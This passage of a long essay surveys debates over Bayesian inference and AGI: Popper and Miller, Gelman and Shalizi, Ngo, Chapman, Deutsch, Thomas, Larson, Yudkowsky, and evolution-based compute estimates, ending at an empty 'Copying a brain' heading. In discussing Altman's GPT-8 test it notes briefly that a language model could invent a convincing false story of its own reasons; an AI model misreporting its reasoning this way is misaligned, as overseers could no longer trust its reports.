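Karl Popper and David Miller attacked the whole idea of inductive support in a short proof published in *Nature* in 1983. The wet street can illustrate it. Let h be "it rained" and e be "the street is wet". Suppose that rain always wets the street, that P(h) is 0.3 and that P(e) is 0.4. Seeing the wet street then raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Popper and Miller divide h into two statements which together are equivalent to it:

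- **h or e**, "it rained or the street is wet", follows from the evidence. Its probability rises from 0.4 to 1.
- **h or not-e**, "it rained or the street is dry", is in their view the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. Its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

For any h and e, learning e changes the probability of "h or not-e" by −(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e)), which is never positive. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence, and that what looks like inductive support is really deductive.

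Richard Jeffrey and other critics replied that "it rained or the street is dry" is the wrong choice for the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. It becomes less probable because the evidence rules out one of the ways it could have been true. Ordinary predictions can become more probable. In the coin example, three heads in four tosses raise the probability that the next toss is heads from 1/2 to 4/6, although nothing about the next toss follows logically from the earlier ones. Popper and Miller could answer that this prediction still shares some of its logical content with the evidence, and so isn't purely beyond it. A program that predicts tosses with Laplace's rule will make the same number of mistakes whoever is right about how to divide up a hypothesis.

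### Models that are known to be false

A different complaint is that Bayesian statisticians don't do what strong Bayesianism describes. A commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* cites *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics*, by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi. The paper defends Bayesian methods but rejects the philosophy that identifies them with rationality. Gelman and Shalizi say the most successful Bayesian work depends on checking and revising models, which the theory of updating leaves out. On their account, the statistician proposes a model, compares its implications with the data, and replaces the model if it does badly.

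Suppose a coin gives 50 tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. A reasoner who uses Laplace's hypotheses will become fairly confident that the chance of heads is near 1/2. Her posterior would be the same if the 25 heads had come in any other order, so she will never notice anything odd by updating alone. To check the model, she can simulate many sets of 50 tosses from it and count how often each set switches between heads and tails. The simulated sets will average about 24 switches and will rarely have more than 35, but the real data have 49. She now knows that the model is wrong, but she can't learn from this check what to replace it with.

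Bayesians can reply that she should have started with a longer list of hypotheses that included alternating coins. That would have made the check unnecessary in this case. But someone has to write the list, and in most scientific work nobody believes that the list includes the true hypothesis.

Under misspecification, where none of the hypotheses is true, updating can make a reasoner almost certain of a false one. Suppose a coin is fair, but she considers only two hypotheses, that its chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6, and starts with equal credence in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses with 516 heads and 484 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds are 1.5^32, or about 430,000 to 1. She started with the correct probability of heads, 1/2, and updating has moved it to almost 0.6. With 484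 heads and 516 tails, she would have been just as certain that the chance was 0.4.

Her predictions are still not as bad as her confidence suggests. A common score for predictions is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Because she started with equal weight on two hypotheses, the probability she gives to the whole sequence is at least half of what the better hypothesis gives it. Her total log loss can therefore exceed that hypothesis's by at most ln 2, about 0.7, however long the sequence is. For the 1,000 tosses above, her loss is about 707.8 and the 0.6 hypothesis's is 707.1, while predicting 1/2 every time would give 693.1.

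This guarantee is useful to a builder because a Bayesian predictor will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis on its list, even if no hypothesis is true. The guarantee applies to log loss and does not carry over to every other measure of error. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen have shown that a standard Bayesian analysis of a simple misspecified regression problem can keep making poor predictions even when a good model is on the list, and they propose slower updating as a remedy. In both cases the builder can, for example, test the system on data it hasn't seen and add hypotheses when it fails.

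Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who wrote *Against strong bayesianism*, takes the point about false models further. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he argues that good reasoners mostly compare models of the world that are true to some degree, whereas Bayesians assign credences to statements that are simply true or false. A spherical model of the Earth is close to the truth and works well for astronomy. But it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which seems ridiculous because it would mean there are no mountains. Newton's mechanics is also strictly false, but much closer to the truth than Aristotle's.

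One commenter thought degrees of truth were a step in the wrong direction, because the real difficulty is that words change meaning with context. A Bayesian could also assign a credence to a claim that is either true or false, such as the claim that Newton's laws predict a certain orbit to within a given error. Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth, even in principle. His objection is still a reason to doubt that good reasoning consists only of credences in plain statements, and to expect that a machine could do well with models that are only roughly right, as physicists do.

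### Logic, relationships and old evidence

Chapman's main criticism is that probability theory can't express enough to be a complete theory of rationality, even with unlimited computation. Probability theory extends propositional logic, the simplest kind of logic, to uncertain statements. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", but it doesn't represent their internal structure, so it can't show that "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" imply that Socrates is mortal. Predicate logic can, because it has variables that stand for objects and can express claims about all of them, or about how several of them are related. Chapman argues that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic.

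Chapman gives the example of the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests on a creature called Edward give a probability of 0.99 that Arthur is his father and 0.99 that Harold is his father, and the probability that Arthur and Harold are the same individual is 0.01. This should weaken the general belief, but Chapman says that working out how is outside the scope of probability theory.

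A rebuttal, *Probability Does Extend Logic* (2016), reports finding no specific problem in which probability theory could not reach a logical conclusion, and treats most of the criticism as a complaint about notation and ambiguous English. Edward's case partly supports the rebuttal. He has two fathers unless Arthur isn't his father, Harold isn't his father, or Arthur and Harold are the same person. The probability that at least one of these holds is no more than 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.03. Anyone with those credences must therefore be at least 97% sure that Edward has two fathers, and at most 3% sure of the general belief. Probability theory answers the question, but only after someone has used predicate logic to see that two different fathers would contradict the general belief.

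Chapman seems right that logic contributes something here that probability doesn't. He says that nobody has a general theory that combines the two freely, and that scientists typically combine them by intuition, which works in particular cases but commonly leads to logical errors. Programmers can combine them too, by giving a machine one component for relationships and another for uncertainty, or by training a system that handles both in some way they don't understand. The machine may make similar errors, which a unified theory might help to prevent, but scientists manage without one.

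The problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980, is also a mismatch between the ideal and good practice. An anomaly in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity, even though astronomers had measured it decades before the theory existed. Bayes' rule doesn't allow for this kind of support. If a reasoner is already certain of evidence E when she considers a new theory H, then P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, so P(H | E) = P(H).

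Some Bayesians answer that Einstein did learn something new, namely that his theory implied the oddity in Mercury's orbit. But this is a logical fact, and the standard theory says he should have been certain of it all along. Others ask what his credence would have been if he hadn't known about the oddity, which is hard to say. Solomonoff induction avoids the problem because it includes every hypothesis from the start and updates their probabilities as each observation arrives. Old evidence is a problem only for reasoners who think of some hypotheses late, which includes every human and any machine that people could build.

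A programmer can work around the problem of old evidence without deciding what credences a scientist such as Einstein should have had. When her program comes up with a new hypothesis, it can score it on stored data as if it had considered the hypothesis from the start. The risk is that the program built the hypothesis to fit those same data. She can reduce this risk by penalising complicated hypotheses or by keeping some data back for a later test.

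### The lookup table and the heat engine

*Against strong bayesianism* (Ngo, 2020) grants for the sake of argument that ideal Bayesian reasoning would get everything right, but says that studying it teaches us little about minds that could exist. Ngo compares ideal Bayesian reasoning to Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that can only look up its next action in an enormous table. If the table lists the best action for every possible series of inputs lasting less than a million years, Blockhead will behave like a perfect superintelligence for all that time.

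No such table could exist. Even at one bit of input per second, a table covering the first five minutes would need more than 2^300 entries, or about 10^90, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Even if someone could build the table, studying it would show how an intelligent machine behaves but not how a smaller machine could work out what to do. Ngo thinks the same is true of a Solomonoff predictor, which gets its answers by simulating every possible universe.

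Ngo supports this with an imagined conversation between Alice, who takes the Bayesian ideal literally, and Bob, who recommends it. Alice asks whether she should consider every far-fetched hypothesis, describe the entire universe in each one and calculate her credences to many decimal places. Bob tells her not to bother. She then asks whether she can stop testing predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing by it. Bob says she can't, because she is biased and might otherwise explain away whatever happens. Bob is left advising her to update often, use base rates and think in degrees of belief. Ngo agrees with much of that advice but thinks each piece should be justified separately, without relying on a theorem about unlimited computation.

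The strongest argument for the Bayesian ideal is the comparison with the Carnot engine. The most efficient heat engine possible turns a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the absolute temperature of the heat source and T₂ that of its surroundings. At 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is one half. No real engine reaches it, but a designer can use the formula to see that a hotter source would help and that an engine already at 48% has little left to gain at these temperatures.

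Another commenter on the post describes a similar case, in which knowing the Bayesian ideal helped him find a mistake. He worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker and realised that part of it was, in effect, multiplying a prior by the weight of the evidence, though nobody there knew this any longer. Engineers had fitted separate exponents to the two factors, and he could see no good reason for them to differ. He investigated and found that the test data overlapped with the training data. Fixing this and making the exponents equal improved the checker. This is one person's account, and the best exponents were equal but differed from 1, the value in Bayes' rule.

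Ngo accepts that idealised limits are sometimes very useful, but says people should show that they work in each new field. The matrix multiplication algorithms that are fastest in the limit, for instance, are impractical for matrices of any realistic size. One weakness of the Carnot comparison is that a designer can calculate the limit for an engine from two temperatures, but nobody can calculate how well Solomonoff induction would predict next year's news, so nobody can say how far a given machine falls short of it. The ideal helps most with small, well-defined problems, such as parts of a spelling checker.

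Even if Ngo is completely right, his criticism doesn't support the view that general intelligence needs a theory of inference first. If the best available theory has little to do with how feasible minds work, a builder who ignores it loses little. Ngo said that in machine learning he sympathized with those who "throw a massive neural network at it". He thought the success of that approach, with so little theory behind it, was a reason to doubt how much the successes of Bayesian methods prove.

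### Where hypotheses come from

Critics in nearly all these disputes complain that Bayesianism doesn't explain where models come from. In Gelman and Shalizi's account, a statistician whose model fails needs another one, and Einstein needed a theory before Mercury's orbit could count as evidence for it. Chapman says that logic and probability are useful only once someone has a model, and that formal methods don't help anyone find one.

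Ngo illustrates the gap between choosing a hypothesis and constructing one by counting bits of evidence. Each bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so thirty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion. Counting bits works well for guessing a stranger's name, where learning that the person is male gives about one bit. But Ngo says that if every physicist with a doctorate in the field had contributed one bit towards a theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics, they would have found it many times over. He argues that they haven't because most of the work is constructing a theory that could be right. He concludes that Bayesianism describes a special case, in which we already have all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is exactly true.

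The criticism that a Bayesian machine can only choose from a fixed list of hypotheses matters more to a builder than most of the others. Such a machine may do very well on familiar problems, but general intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar ones, where the right answer may not be on the list.

Hypothesis formation can be at least partly formalised, although a commenter on *Against strong bayesianism* concludes that it can't be formalised at all. Another commenter points out that someone who fits polynomials to data may arrive at a parabola, which someone who fits only straight lines never will. A program that tries polynomials of higher and higher degree therefore forms hypotheses by a completely formal rule, though it can only produce polynomials. Solomonoff's list of all programs removes that restriction, but no computer could carry out the calculation it requires.

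Formal rules can generate hypotheses, but it is hard to generate good ones without too much computation. A builder needs a process that finds a few promising candidates among far too many to test. Bayesian theory doesn't provide one, and nobody has a complete account of how people do it. But scientists hypothesized Neptune's existence and developed general relativity without such an account, so a machine may not need one either.

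## Must someone explain how new ideas arise before a machine can have them?

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computation, thinks that people must explain how new ideas arise before they can build a machine that has them. He made the case in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. He believes that physics guarantees thinking machines are possible, but that people can't build one yet because a philosophical theory is missing.

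### From physics to a gap in philosophy

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some computer program could do whatever a human brain does.
2. What makes a mind general is its ability to create new explanations.
3. Minds create explanations by conjecture and criticism, and never derive them from experience.
4. Nobody can produce such a program by stating in advance what it should output.
5. So its builders must first find out how conjecture and criticism create knowledge, which is a problem for philosophy.

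The claim about physics rests on the universality of computation. In the abridged essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch says that a program on a general-purpose computer could emulate any physical object in as much detail as we like, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a largely sympathetic commentary, argues more briefly that if the brain does it, a machine presumably can. Both arguments imply that a suitable program exists in principle, but neither helps anyone find it.

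Deutsch's standard for general intelligence is stricter than the usual one because he requires new explanations, so a program could match people at most jobs and still fall short. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A general intelligence, he says, could decide in mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists among the points of one of his talks that progress in AI is not progress in general intelligence.

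The claim about conjecture comes from Popper. Deutsch recalls seeing a year that began with 19 on the calendar for thousands of consecutive days, and not being surprised when it changed to one that began with 20. After 10,000 days of seeing 19, Laplace's rule would have given a probability of 10,001/10,002 to the year still beginning with 19 on 1 January 2000. Deutsch expected the change because he knew how people number years, and he denies that repetition could have taught him that.

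His example counts against the crudest kind of induction. A learner that saw whole dates, not just two digits, might work out how the digits change. In Solomonoff induction, a program that counts is short enough to have much of the weight before 2000. But a real learner must find the counting program among all the others, and Deutsch wants that step explained. He says even imitation requires this step. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in wood and gather kindling has to guess that he is making a fire, and Bayesian updating can only choose among or adjust the guesses she already has.

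Deutsch argues that nobody can specify in advance the ability to create new explanations. He imagines a customer ordering a program that will output a new explanation of dark matter. If she lists the explanations she would accept, none of them will be new, because she already has them.

People can often recognise an answer they didn't know beforehand. A programmer who asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 can quickly check the answer, 83 × 97. She could similarly have a program generate hypotheses about dark matter, work out what each implies and compare the results with astronomers' records, but far too many hypotheses would fit. Deutsch holds that a good explanation is also hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of the evidence, but nobody has turned that idea into a general test that a program can run. The argument therefore depends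 on whether a machine can tell whether an explanation is good. Deutsch doubts it, and objects that an automated search for a thinking program would need a judge that can already think.

Deutsch wants more than Popper provided. Popper wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that inventing a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor is open to it. A programmer who accepts all of Popper's philosophy knows that her machine must guess and criticise, but not how to make it guess well. Deutsch agrees that clearing away misconceptions won't by itself provide the answer.

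He thinks a single idea may be all that is missing. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he infers that the information needed to do this lies in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This inference is weak because a small genetic change could complete a mechanism whose other parts chimpanzees already have, and a programmer would have to supply those parts too.

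### An argument about language models

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) applies Deutsch's ideas to large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Thomas argues that a lack of theory is holding back general intelligence, and that more data and larger models won't make up for it. He defines general intelligence as the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge. By this definition, prehistoric people had it, while many modern AI systems are highly competent but have little intelligence.

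Thomas's central argument is that a language model works within a fixed set of hypotheses. The model's design, vocabulary and maximum input length determine a family of possible predictors, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training moves the model from one member of the family to another but never enlarges the family. Thomas compares this to a pocket calculator, whose circuits also fix in advance what it can compute. If no predictor in the family avoids a certain error, training can't correct it, and engineers have to change the design.

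This is true, but a fixed family can be enormous. A model with a hundred billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(1.6 trillion) possible settings. Human genes also limit the brains that people can develop, yet people can still form new hypotheses. With enough memory, a fixed machine that can write and run programs can express any hypothesis a computer can express. Deutsch relies on this universality. Thomas would say that the model did not extend itself, because engineers supplied the memory and the ability to run programs. This objection doesn't settle whether the model can find good hypotheses once it has both.

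Thomas's argument about causes is more precise. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time. If the first lamp controls the second, forcing the first on will leave the second on 90% of the time. If the second controls the first, forcing the first on will not affect the second, which will still be on half the time. Someone who only watches the lamps would see the same record in both cases. Thomas concludes that Bayesian updating on such records, however long, cannot reveal what an intervention would do.

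A Bayesian who can switch the lamps herself can test which arrangement is right. Suppose she gives each arrangement a credence of 1/2, forces the first lamp on ten times, and finds the second on nine times. The odds in favour of the first arrangement are then about 40 to 1. So the result limits learners that only watch, and has little bearing on machines that act or that read reports of other people's experiments. The experiment doesn't answer Thomas's broader point that somebody had to think of the two arrangements before she could use updating to choose between them. His appeal to Popper and Miller's proof adds less, since that proof doesn't show that a program will predict badly.

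Thomas also explains why language models may seem to have new ideas when, in his view, they don't. The person in the conversation chooses the questions, notices mistakes, brings in outside facts, and keeps only the promising replies. Thomas calls the result "borrowed intelligence" because the insight is in the person's memory and notes, while the model's parameters haven't changed.

He offers definitions and some design principles, such as building models of the world in which one mechanism can change without disturbing the others, but he does not claim to have the missing theory. His proposals may be useful, but they don't show that a system trained another way could never learn to represent mechanisms separately.

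### Larson on abduction

Erik Larson's version of the argument doesn't rely on Popper or physics. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argues that people constantly use abduction to understand ordinary events and conversation, and that deduction, induction and abduction can't be reduced to one another. He classes machine learning as automated induction because it generalises from examples. Nobody knows how to program abduction in general. If he is right, more data and faster computers would improve machines' induction but wouldn't make them capable of abduction.

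Peirce gave abduction a form, which for the wet street goes like this. The street is surprisingly wet. If it had rained, we would expect the street to be wet. So there is reason to suspect that it rained. Deductive logic treats this as a fallacy, because something else, such as the broken hydrant, could have wet the street. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the form doesn't explain where ideas come from, because the rain already appears in the second statement, so anyone who can fill in the form has already had the idea. And almost anything the resident knows could bear on her guess, including the forecast, the roadworks and her neighbour's habit of washing his car.

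Programs have performed narrow kinds of abduction since the 1980s. Some look for the smallest set of diseases that would explain a patient's symptoms, but they choose from a list that people have supplied. Larson is right that this falls far short of what the resident does.

Larson's claim that learning from examples can't replace abduction is less secure. A pupil who learns long division from worked examples uses induction to learn a procedure for deduction. Similarly, a machine might learn a procedure for making good guesses from many examples of them. Larson can reply that good guesses depend too much on unfamiliar circumstances for any collection of examples to teach the skill. That may be true, but it is a claim about what training can achieve, which the division of inference into three kinds doesn't settle.

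Even so, the myth in his title is only that general machine intelligence is inevitable. He treats whether people will ever build it as an open scientific question.

### A logician and a Bayesian

People can reach the theory-first view, or something close to it, without rejecting Bayes. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, approached the problem from logic in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He had belonged to a movement inspired by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, whose members hoped to write down common sense as axioms in predicate logic before anyone wrote the programs that would use it. He came to believe that this could work only if much of everyday thought was deductive, and that too little of it is.

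Logicians had tried to go beyond deduction by adding default rules, such as the rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. McDermott and Steve Hanks showed how such rules can fail, in an example known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at Fred. We conclude that Fred dies, which is one exception to the rule that things stay as they are. But in another story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. That story also has one exception, so a logic that selects the story with the fewest exceptions doesn't determine whether Fred dies.

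Later researchers found ways to get the right answer about Fred. McDermott's wider complaint was that nobody had a general theory of non-deductive inference that could justify the conclusions people draw. He thought researchers would have to write programs without such a theory and study what they did, even if they couldn't justify each inference independently. So he shared much of Larson's diagnosis, but took the missing theory as a reason to stop formalising knowledge before writing programs.

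Yudkowsky, a strong Bayesian, was much less willing to build before understanding. His parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) describes people who can add by instinct without knowing how they do it. Their engineers build machines that store separate facts, such as that seven plus six is thirteen. Some want to store more facts, while others propose training a neural network, imitating evolution or waiting for faster computers. All these proposals seem reasonable to people who don't understand addition. Yudkowsky concludes that they should try to understand it instead of trying to work around their ignorance.

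In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how a network works can't be what makes it work. He also said that even if people could build a mind without understanding it, they would have no reason to expect it to do anything good.

The point about ignorance is correct, but networks might work anyway. Yudkowsky accepted something like this in another 2008 work, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, where he wrote that growing computing power steadily lowers the barrier to building AI without a deep understanding of cognition. He therefore thought that building AI without understanding was a bad and dangerous plan, but not an impossible one.

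### From "nobody can state it" to "no machine can have it"

People can do many things by methods that nobody can state. A six-year-old's sentences follow rules of grammar that linguists still haven't completely written down. Since people can have a method that nobody can state, a theory-first argument has to rely on the narrower claim that nobody can put a method into a machine without being able to state it.

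Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of such engines. People took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. But nobody could have built the atomic bomb by tinkering, without knowing about nuclear fission and chain reactions.

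One difference is whether builders can see partial success. An engine that pumps a little more water than the last one is an improvement, but a tinkerer couldn't tell from a small lump of uranium that a larger one would explode. Deutsch thinks intelligence is more like the bomb. He says there is no reason to expect a program to be closer to being a person because it keeps a judge unsure for longer. If he is right, builders could improve their programs for decades without getting nearer to general intelligence. This is the best reason to think that the theory must come first, but Deutsch gives little evidence for this claim about how intelligence depends on design.

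Deutsch's own premise that a program can emulate any physical object implies a way to build the machine without the theory, because such a program could emulate a brain. Somebody who copied a brain accurately enough would have a machine that creates explanations, and she might have no idea how it does so. She would need to know which physical details matter and how to record them, which nobody can yet do for a human brain, but that would take better neuroscience and measuring equipment, not a theory of how ideas arise. Deutsch says the whole problem is a matter of philosophy and not of neurophysiology, which can't be strictly true if copying would work.

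Evolution produced people without any theory. Deutsch calls this the only known case of thought originating in the universe. He considers repeating it with programs in a virtual environment, but objects that if it succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without creating vast suffering. This is a serious reason not to try, though it doesn't show that the experiment would fail.

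So the claim that nobody can build the machine without the theory is too strong if it covers every possible method. Deutsch and Larson could still be right that no practical method will succeed without it.

### What would prove them wrong

McDermott's critique would fail if someone produced a general theory of non-deductive inference, or showed that axioms and deduction are enough for common sense. A machine that reasoned well in ways nobody could justify would not count against the critique.

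Larson's claim is easier to test because it concerns methods already in use. In his book he discusses Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Working out what "it" means seems to require common sense, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, reports that language models trained further on such problems had passed 90% accuracy by 2019. Larson could answer that the sentences turned out not to require abduction, but to keep his claim testable he would have to say in advance which tasks do.

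Thomas says that no test of general intelligence can be definitive, and that good tests would draw on a theory of how the particular system works. This makes his view hard to refute, since a critic would need a theory before testing whether one is necessary. But if his account of borrowed intelligence is right, language models should stop producing new explanatory knowledge when nobody is steering them or picking out their best results, and people can check whether they do.

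Yudkowsky has largely dropped the suggestion that understanding must come first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and warn that companies may reach superhuman intelligence this way without understanding what they have made. He described this danger in 2008, and it is now his main objection.

Deutsch has accepted a specific test of general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that he spoke with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity (the problem of uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics) and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had considered and why it chose this one. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI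 CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...*, Deutsch agreed that this would show general intelligence.

Deutsch's agreement is consistent with his 2019 essay. In it, he wrote that programmers should give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, but also that we would know a general intelligence when we saw one, and that recognising it wouldn't help anyone create it. Altman's example is a case of recognition. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes a later comment in which Deutsch says that nobody can test for general intelligence as people test software. He says we know that people have it "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations.

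For Deutsch, the model's reasons for choosing the problem matter as much as the physics. If a model solved quantum gravity because a user told it to, its motivation would have come from the user. A convincing story about its reasons is weak evidence by itself, since a language model can easily invent one, and people often misreport their own reasons too. Judges would have to compare the story with records of what the model did.

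If a model passed, the effect on Deutsch's argument would depend on how it was built. If OpenAI had used training methods like today's, with no new theory of how explanations arise, he would have to concede that builders didn't need the theory. A failure would prove very little, because every physicist so far has failed too. Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of subjects. That objection carries more weight under the usual definition of general intelligence than under Deutsch's, which is about creating explanations.

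Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that is easier to judge. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The judges would know the answer, and Einstein showed that the task is possible. But if the judges also set the problem, the system would not have to choose it.

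Hassabis is looking for much the same ability as Deutsch. In Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that formulating the right questions and hypotheses separates great scientists from good ones. But the other obstacles he lists are uneven performance, poor long-term planning and models' inability to keep learning after release, and he does not mention a missing theory of knowledge.

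## Can search or learning stand in for understanding?

People who think general intelligence can be built before there is a theory of inference usually cite evolution. Natural selection produced general intelligence without understanding anything, so it can arise without such a theory. How much this should encourage an engineer depends on how much luck and work evolution required.

### The argument from evolution

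The roboticist Hans Moravec compared builders of intelligent machines to the people who first tried to build aircraft. Birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this idea into a formal argument, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* He reasons that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

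Most of the dispute is about whether evolution having produced intelligence means that people can too. One reason to think so is that a problem a blind process can solve can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it too, by some method. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this relies on confidence in engineers, which the history of life doesn't support and which, if strong enough, would make the appeal to evolution unnecessary.

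Another reason is that engineers could repeat the process. An evolutionary algorithm makes varied copies of candidate programs, keeps the ones that score best, and starts again from those. Nobody running it would have to understand how the winning program reasons, but the computer would have to do as much useful selection as nature did.

### A success that observers were bound to see

Both reasons assume that the evolution of intelligence wasn't a fluke, and our own existence is poor evidence for that. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everybody who wonders about it lives on a planet where it happened. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

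Philosophers disagree about what a person can infer from her own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of some class of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Both hypotheses imply that every member of that class will find that evolution produced intelligence on her planet, so this observation favours neither.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers like her exist. The easy hypothesis implies about 10^1000 times as many, so its odds against the hard one rise by that factor. Almost no evidence from biology could outweigh that. Many people will distrust a rule that settles a biological question with so little biological evidence. The rule also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like herself should be certain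 that there are.

People who reject it need evidence that observers weren't bound to find, and octopuses provide some. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants have all since evolved good memories and tool use. Intelligent observers needed this to happen only in their own line of descent, so the fact that it happened in several suggests it wasn't very difficult. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or the final change from clever animal to person. We have only one example of that change, though humans may have prevented a second by taking over the niche.

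The timing of intelligence on Earth is another clue to how many hard steps it required. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On planets where all n happen in time, the chance that they are complete by a fraction f of the habitable period is about f^n. If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, f is 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With a hundred, only about one in five billion would. Earth's history therefore fits a few hard steps quite well but is hard to reconcile with hundreds.

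The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has happened since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. A single hard step would fit Deutsch's view that programmers may be missing only one idea. The biological evidence therefore strengthens the argument from evolution without ruling out his view.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that animal brains have performed about 10^41 operations since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds, or some 600 million years, ago. She assumed that a typical ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10^4 operations a second. With about 10^21 such animals alive at any moment, that makes 10^25 operations a second. A later essay on her forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives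 the total as 10^45, but her report has 10^41.

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They estimated that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons, a tenth of them in insects, and that simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 over the year. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The lower end looks like a mistake, because the least demanding models they mention need at least one operation per neuron for each simulated second. Running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time would therefore need at least 10^34 operations per second. That would raise the lowest total to about 3 × 10^41, close to Cotra's.

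Neither estimate includes the world the animals lived in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects some that do:

- Ege Erdil's estimate for the whole Earth, based on thermodynamics, is 10^45 operations.
- Another critic's estimate, for simulating the Earth's molecules, is 10^60.
- Erdil would also multiply Cotra's figure by up to a million to allow for the chance that evolution on Earth was lucky.

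Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a simulation would need so much physical detail, because engineers could design simpler surroundings that reward abstract reasoning directly. Engineers could also avoid much of the waste in natural selection, a great deal of which goes into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

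Companies rarely publish these figures, but outside estimates put the largest training runs near 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times larger. By her estimate, such a run does as much computation as the world's animals did in 50 seconds. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the computation available for training has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate the gap would take roughly 26 years to close, if the supply of chips, electricity and money could keep up.

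Nobody will repeat evolution by brute force soon, so a builder needs a far more efficient search. Cotra argues that efficient searches exist. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 operations to train, less computation than evolution used in one second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. She gave only about a 10% chance that building AI able to transform the economy with 2020 methods would take more computation than evolution used.

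Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, doubts the details of Cotra's calculation but accepts that as much computation as evolution used would very probably produce something as intelligent as humans. A selection effect weakens that conclusion, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. If Earth was lucky, a single rerun of evolution would probably not produce human-level intelligence.

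### Copying a brain

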